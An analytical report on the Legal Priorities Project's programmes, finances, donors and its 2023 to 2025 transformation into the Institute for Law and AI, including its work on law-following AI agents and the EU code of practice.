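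Michael Livermore, who won a second prize, proposed in *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022) that the regulatory review office lead a search for catastrophic risks that the government could reduce at a justifiable cost, rather than wait for agencies to send it rules.

LPP attributed its doubts about the competition's effect to timing and "coordination difficulties". But it could still have used the entries in its own public comments, as it had always planned, because the budget office published its draft circular on 6 April 2023, eight months after the entry deadline. *LawAI’s thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis* (Winter, Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) set out LPP's response that June, but the body of the text mentions neither the competition nor the winning papers.

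Winter and colleagues welcomed a footnote in the draft about catastrophic risks that could impose costs on future generations, and asked for more. They said agencies should have to look a minimum number of years ahead and consider even very unlikely catastrophes. Agencies should also normally break down costs and benefits by group, they said, with future generations as one group. They also suggested a discount rate of zero for some irreversible harms.

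The government issued the final version of Circular A-4 on 9 November 2023. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023), the government told agencies to look far enough ahead to capture all benefits and costs, which comes close to one of LPP's requests. But it left them free to decide when to break down effects by group. Many others had commented on the draft, so even the changes LPP wanted are weak evidence of its influence. LPP's posts about the competition predate the final text and do not show whether any entry affected it.

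The new circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to other final rules from January 2025. On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version. The order was published in the Federal Register as *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). Cordes, an economist who had reviewed the 2023 draft for the government, confirms the return to the 2003 text in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026).

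LPP had justified the competition partly by arguing that this guidance had been stable across administrations, so amendments to it would have lasting effects. It wrongly dated the circular to 1993, which made the record look ten years longer than it was. The guidance had in fact lasted almost two decades under presidents of both parties, which was still a reasonable basis for optimism. But this showed only that governments had left an old document unchanged, and a new, contested revision was much easier to undo.

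### The Hamburg forum and the reading groups

In June 2022, LPP and Amal Sethi of the University of Hamburg held what LPP called the first conference on longtermism and the law. It attracted more senior applicants than the institute, with 25 professors of various ranks among the 67. LPP admitted 29 applicants, though elsewhere it gives the number of participants as 30. Participants rated the conference 8.9 out of 10 on the same question about recommending it. Eight months later, one participant reported using feedback from the conference in a paper on human rights and AI safety that a journal had since accepted.

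Participants rated the forum highly, but LPP thought it might have been too broad and said it would consider narrower events in future, such as one on how the law should regulate catastrophic risks from large language models. The ratings are consistent with this concern, because people can enjoy a broad conference and make useful contacts there without making much progress on any one legal question.

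The reading groups were much cheaper. From late 2021, LPP offered students at ITAM, Winter's university in Mexico City, about $1,500 to organise a one-semester group on longtermism and effective altruism. It paid for four student initiatives in 2022, so the total was probably around $6,000, less than the stipend of a single fellow in 2023. LPP reported that at least two organisers who had not known about longtermism went on to paid effective altruist work in Latin America. That would be very good value if the groups were responsible, but students could also have learned about these ideas in the course on law and effective altruism that Winter taught at ITAM.

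### What became of participants

LPP named several people who had moved into related work. Maas and Villalobos, both 2021 fellows, joined LPP. Cecil Abungu, a 2020 fellow, became an LPP research affiliate and started the ILINA Fellowship in Nairobi. Sethi got the idea for the Hamburg forum after the 2021 fellowship. Among other former staff and participants, Renan Araújo became a research manager at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to effective altruism, and Leonie Koessler went to GovAI.

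These careers do not show how effective LPP's programmes were, because LPP chose people who were able, interested and often already heading in this direction. Maas is the clearest case, since LPP's research agenda had cited Maas's work on AI months before the fellowship began. The fellowship may well have brought Maas to LPP, but Maas was already working on the subject. LPP's list of people who took up such careers after meeting or first exploring the ideas through LPP even includes Schuett, one of LPP's founders.

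The list also does not show how typical these outcomes were. LPP took 21 fellows in 2020 and 2021 and 35 people at the institute, and named those whose later work it was pleased with, but it did not report how many returned to ordinary legal careers. Some participants' own accounts are more informative because they describe a particular decision. One participant in the institute turned down a job at a corporate law firm and looked for policy work instead. This is still a self-report to the organisers, and the person may have had doubts about corporate law before going to Oxford.

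LPP could have learned more by asking the applicants it rejected what they were doing a few years later. It turned away 199 fellowship applicants in 2020 and 2021, some of whom must have come close to getting in. If many of them were also working on existential risk, the fellowship probably made less difference than its alumni suggest. If few were, LPP would have had much better evidence for its programmes than any rating out of ten.

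## Funding and the change into the Institute for Law and AI

The Legal Priorities Project spent about $1.1 million on research and events in 2022. It reported raising about $1.3 million that year and said it needed at least $1.1 million more to continue at the same size. It raised less than that in 2023 and ended the year with net assets equal to less than three months of spending. Two years later, renamed the Institute for Law and AI and working only on AI, it was spending $5.1 million a year.

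### The accounts

LPP's legal entity, Legal Priorities, Inc., has to file a tax return every year, so outsiders can check what LPP reported. These are the totals from the returns on ProPublica.

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $156,499 | $50,388 | $106,111 |
| 2021 | $750,428 | $439,049 | $413,824 |
| 2022 | $1,458,617 | $1,144,643 | $727,798 |
| 2023 | $963,314 | $1,116,668 | $225,945 |
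| 2024 | $7,852,814 | $2,055,293 | $6,023,466 |

The 2022 tax return confirms LPP's spending figure but shows about $160,000 more income than the $1.3 million LPP said it had raised. LPP may have counted a grant in a different year than its accountants did, or left out the money for its writing competition. The lower figure made its fundraising look slightly worse than it was, so LPP had no obvious motive to misreport it.

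Donations fell by 40% in 2023, to $870,664. LPP also earned $92,650 from services, the first such income in its returns. This may have come from selling research, which LPP had said in its 2022 report it was considering, mainly to organisations concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

Spending hardly changed, so LPP made a loss of about $153,000 in 2023. But its net assets fell by about $502,000, and ProPublica's summary of the return does not explain the other $348,000. The difference most likely involves either FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange that had supported LPP, or an ordinary correction to the accounts.

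### The donors

Between late 2019 and the end of 2022, LPP applied for 14 grants. It received ten in full and three in part, and was waiting to hear about the remaining one. This is a strong record for a new organisation, though it also suggests that LPP mostly applied to funders who already shared its views.

In April 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund, part of the effective altruism movement, gave the Legal Priorities Project $135,000, according to the fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report. The grant was for hiring staff to do longtermist legal research and for strengthening the project's operations. It was the third-largest of 27 grants in that round, most of which went to individuals.

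Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave LPP another $265,000 that year for general support. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) describes how he chose what to fund. Six recommenders estimated how much good additional money would do at each applicant, and the donors decided how much to trust each recommender. The system favours applicants that at least one recommender is excited about, and any recommender can veto an official endorsement. LPP therefore probably had at least one keen supporter and certainly no veto, but the grant does not show how the six rated it on average.

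The two grants made up just over half of LPP's income for 2021, and their sources were not fully independent of each other. Oliver Habryka helped manage the Long-Term Future Fund and was also one of the six recommenders. Tallinn also gave the Long-Term Future Fund $675,000 in the same round.

LPP then became much more dependent on one donor. By late July 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the exchange's longtermist charity, had listed three grants connected with LPP. The largest was $700,000 for a year of salaries and running costs. Another $480,000 was for research and outreach, including two new hires and a summer institute in Oxford for law students from outside the United States. The institute's intended audience partly explains why so few of its applicants came from leading American law schools. The third, of $137,500, paid for the writing competition.

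Together these grants were worth $1,317,500, or 90% of LPP's income for 2022 if FTX paid them all that year. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Web searches found no record of whether FTX had paid in full or whether LPP had to return any money. The bankruptcy estate recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, so LPP may have repaid some of its grants. It may also have recorded a promised grant as income and written it off when the money didn't arrive. Even if all of the unexplained $348,000 was FTX money, LPP kept about $1.1 million of its 2022 income, and no other donor on the public record gave nearly that much.

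The next known grants came from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder close to effective altruism. It gave $170,000 for general support and $75,000 for the summer fellowship in law and AI. Longterm Wiki's *Legal Priorities Project* entry dates the first grant to June 2023 and the second to August. At $10,000 a fellow, the second grant would have covered seven stipends, which fits LPP's plan to take five to ten fellows.

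| Funder | Date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | April 2021 | Research staff and operations | $135,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | First half of 2021 | General support | $265,000 |
| FTX Future Fund | By July 2022 | A year of salaries and running costs | $700,000 |
| FTX Future Fund | By July 2022 | Research, outreach, summer institute | $480,000 |
| FTX Future Fund | By July 2022 | Writing competition | $137,500 |
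| Open Philanthropy | June 2023 | General support | $170,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | August 2023 | Summer fellowship | $75,000 |

In its 2022 report, LPP acknowledged that it had relied mainly on large effective altruist grantmakers and that some of them had recently cut back. It wanted to avoid depending on a handful of donors, "or even a single major donor". It did not say there how much of its own money had come from FTX, which readers needed to know to judge how serious the problem was. LPP also pointed out that a group working on neglected topics will, almost by definition, struggle to find many donors. This also means that a group can make fundraising easier by moving to a topic that is becoming popular.

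### Why LPP turned to AI

LPP gave five reasons for its shift to AI. It now expected transformative AI much sooner. ChatGPT, Bing Chat and GPT-4 had made legal academics and policymakers take AI seriously. Researchers increasingly agreed on measures that would reduce the risk, such as safety evaluations and controls on the computing power that AI developers need. The FTX crisis had made academics and policymakers less receptive to longtermism. Finally, LPP thought it had done enough work on the general protection of future generations that more would bring diminishing returns.

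Only the first reason is about the risk itself. If a dangerous technology is ten years away rather than forty, slow academic work on constitutional rights has much less time to help. LPP wrote that it had not anticipated this change two and a half years earlier. It cited recent analyses by others for the shorter timelines and did not make its own forecast. That was reasonable for a group of lawyers, but it meant that the most important premise of the new strategy depended on other people's analyses.

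The second and third reasons are about whether legal work on AI could succeed. LPP thought attention to AI might now lead governments to act on the risk of AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend. It might also lead them to recognise AI's power but ignore that risk, and pass bad laws that would be hard to undo. LPP thought legal research was useful in both cases.

This is plausible, but it is in tension with LPP's earlier reasoning. In 2020 LPP had counted wide attention to nuclear war as a reason to work on something else, but it now counted growing attention to AI as a reason to work on AI. The two positions are consistent if many people were discussing AI while few could draft a sound law on it. LPP did not include this argument in its list of reasons, though LawAI later said there had been a clear gap in rigorous legal research on AI.

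The last two reasons explain why LPP would leave general work on future generations, but not why it would choose AI. It could have moved to biological risks instead. Laurens Prins had already interviewed biosecurity experts, drawn up ten intermediate objectives and surveyed a wider group about which of them mattered most.

These two reasons are also in tension. LPP said it had succeeded in making the case that protecting future generations was common sense, just as the people it most needed to persuade were becoming more suspicious of that case. Perhaps the research had gone as far as it usefully could while the political climate became less favorable. If so, LPP had achieved less than it suggested, and some of its earlier success may have depended on longtermism's good reputation.

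The five reasons do not include money, though it probably mattered. When FTX failed, LPP lost what was probably its largest donor. Open Philanthropy described LPP's work as reducing existential risks from AI and biosecurity threats, did not mention legal rights for future generations, and classed the fellowship grant under risks from advanced AI. LPP's reserves were shrinking, so it had good financial reasons to do more of what this funder wanted.

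Money cannot fully explain the change. LPP said the shift had started in 2022, most of which passed before FTX collapsed, and it hired Maas that year to work on law and AI. LPP would probably have moved towards AI anyway. The loss of FTX's money and the damage to longtermism's reputation may better explain why it gave up nearly everything else.

### What changed in the work

LPP turned these reasons into fairly specific plans. If transformative AI was coming soon, an American company would probably build it, so American law mattered more. The topics LPP listed included the First Amendment; Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post; and the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise an agency's most consequential decisions. An agency that tried to license AI models under an old statute could lose in court because of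 that doctrine alone.

LPP also wanted to write more reports and short introductions, because they reach decision-makers faster than journal articles. It would focus on particular measures, working out which ones governments and companies could take, which they should take, and which the law already allowed or required. It planned no major new projects on general protection for future generations, though it might join one if a good opportunity came up.

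In May 2023, LPP planned to do more work on AI but not to work on it exclusively. It still listed biosecurity among its ongoing projects and said it would watch for legal leverage outside the United States. Its main publications that autumn, the literature reviews by Maas and Villalobos, were reports, as planned, but had little to do with American law. LPP had not yet hired the senior American lawyer it wanted, so what it published depended partly on the staff it already had.

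Tax returns list O'Keefe and Leung, the two directors who worked at OpenAI, as leaving the board soon afterwards, in September 2023. The 2024 return lists O'Keefe as the paid director of research. Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, joined the board in April 2024. Hiring O'Keefe strengthened the group's expertise in American law, and the two departures reduced the board's potential conflict of interest, although O'Keefe's years at OpenAI remained relevant to research on AI companies.

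### The new name and mission

LPP was still using its old name on 28 November 2023 and was publicly using the new one by 7 February 2024. Web searches found no announcement of the change. EA Forum editors renamed LPP's existing entry instead of starting a new one. The legal entity was still called Legal Priorities, Inc. in its 2024 tax return.

The organization's mission changed more than its legal paperwork did. Siviq, a site that republishes nonprofit filings, has both the old and new mission statements. The old one gives the launch mission of researching the world's most pressing problems, along with a vision of a world whose laws protect future generations. The new one describes LawAI as a think tank that researches and advises on the legal challenges of AI, in the belief that sound legal analysis will promote "security, welfare, and the rule of law".

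The old mission allowed LPP to change its subject if it found a more important one, which is how it came to focus on AI. The new mission and name commit it to law and AI, so it could hardly switch to pandemics, for example, if it came to think they mattered more. The fixed subject lets it hire specialists and build expertise without reconsidering its focus every year, which took months of internal discussion in 2022.

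The new mission also leaves out future generations and existential risk. This may reflect a change of belief, a change of language or both. LPP had written that it was learning to present its arguments to policymakers without polarising them, and few politicians of any party object to security, welfare or the rule of law. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* does not contain the word "longtermism", and it contains "existential risk" only once, in a profile of a former fellow. Winter still wrote that legal decisions in the coming years could plausibly shape humanity's path for decades, a much shorter horizon than the centuries LPP used to ask law professors about.

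LawAI now explains the change in two sentences. It says that after looking at problems from pandemic preparedness to institutional design, it became convinced that AI was the most important legal challenge of the time, and that the lack of rigorous research on AI led it to work only on that. This matches part of what LPP wrote in 2023, but omits longtermism's damaged reputation, the diminishing returns and the loss of donors. A short page for newcomers has to leave things out, but including any of these factors would make the decision look less like a pure judgement about priorities.

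### LawAI in 2025

By the end of 2025, LawAI had 28 staff, up from 20 a year earlier. They worked in teams for American law, European law and new legal ideas. Its main offices were in Washington and Cambridge, England. It spent $5.1 million that year, 71% of it on staff.

The American team did much of what LPP had planned in 2023, working on computing power, liability and insurance, and the powers and procedures of regulators. When Congress considered a moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, the team argued that the proposal raised serious problems under the Byrd Rule, which limits what the Senate can include in such bills. LawAI said that it briefed congressional staff and that its memos circulated widely. The Senate rejected the moratorium, but this does not show that the memos changed any votes.

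Winter advised the European AI Office on the safety and security chapter of the code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The voluntary code helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Few legal research groups advise so directly on the text of a major rule. Winter's role is much stronger evidence of access than the mention of unnamed policymakers in LPP's 2022 report, although LawAI did not say which passages Winter influenced.

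LawAI also works with the University of Cambridge to edit a legal commentary on the same part of the AI Act. Two of LawAI's former research scholars joined the AI Office in 2025, and two more accepted offers for 2026. People who helped to write and apply the rules make the commentary better informed, but they may also be slower to criticise those rules. LawAI's annual report does not discuss this.

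The third team, Legal Frontiers, is best known for its work on "law-following AI". O'Keefe, Winter and two co-authors proposed that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal actions, even when a user orders them. This approach would stop an agent from acting, whereas liability law punishes people after the agent has done harm. Winter told the European Parliament that laws were a more legitimate standard than a private company's values because they come from democratic decisions, and that voters could change an agent's behaviour by changing the law.

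The argument for law-following AI agents is strongest for clear prohibitions in working democracies. Much law is vague, differs between countries or depends on a judge's view of the facts. LawAI refers to agents obeying "some set of laws", which leaves open the hardest choice, which laws they should obey. A government that controls the legislature could also make abuses legal, and law-following agents would then help carry them out. Alan Rozenshtein, a visiting fellow at LawAI, warned of a related danger in 2025. He argued that presidents have always had to rely on officials who might refuse or delay, and that AI could remove that restraint. Legal Frontiers has since extended the idea of law-following agents to international law, with a paper by Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi on agents that would follow treaties.

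LawAI reported 6,089 fellowship applications in 2025, 9.5 times the 638 it reported for 2024. This comparison overstates the growth, because the 2025 total includes other seasonal fellowships as well as the summer one, and because 2024 was a low starting point. The summer fellowship alone had 4,971 applications in 2025, almost six times the 864 LPP received in summer 2023. LawAI's figures also conflict. It described the 4,971 as 6.8 times the previous summer's figure, which implies about 730 applications in summer 2024, more than the 638 it gave for all its fellowships that year.

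For 2026, LawAI announced its first winter fellowship, a summer school on law-following AI, new legal entities in Britain and the EU, and research on using AI to automate parts of government and legal compliance. It called its general approach "radical optionality", meaning that governments should build the knowledge, staff and legal powers to respond quickly to AI without committing themselves too early to detailed rules. It expected to increase its staff by half in each of the next two years, to about 63 people by the end of 2027. If costs grew at the same rate, it would need about $11.5 million that year.

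It is not clear where this money would come from. Founders Pledge's *Institute for Law & AI (LawAI)* recommends the group to donors, saying it fills a critical gap and could use considerably more funding, but the page names no law that LawAI improved. LawAI thanked a "diverse group" of supporters in its 2025 report without naming them. According to Grantable, which compiles tax filings, $4,974,689 of LawAI's 2024 income came through the National Philanthropic Trust, which passes on money from donors whose names it need not publish. That was 65% of LawAI's donations for the year. LawAI had far more money than in 2022, but if this sum came from one donor, it was still dependent in the way that had worried LPP.
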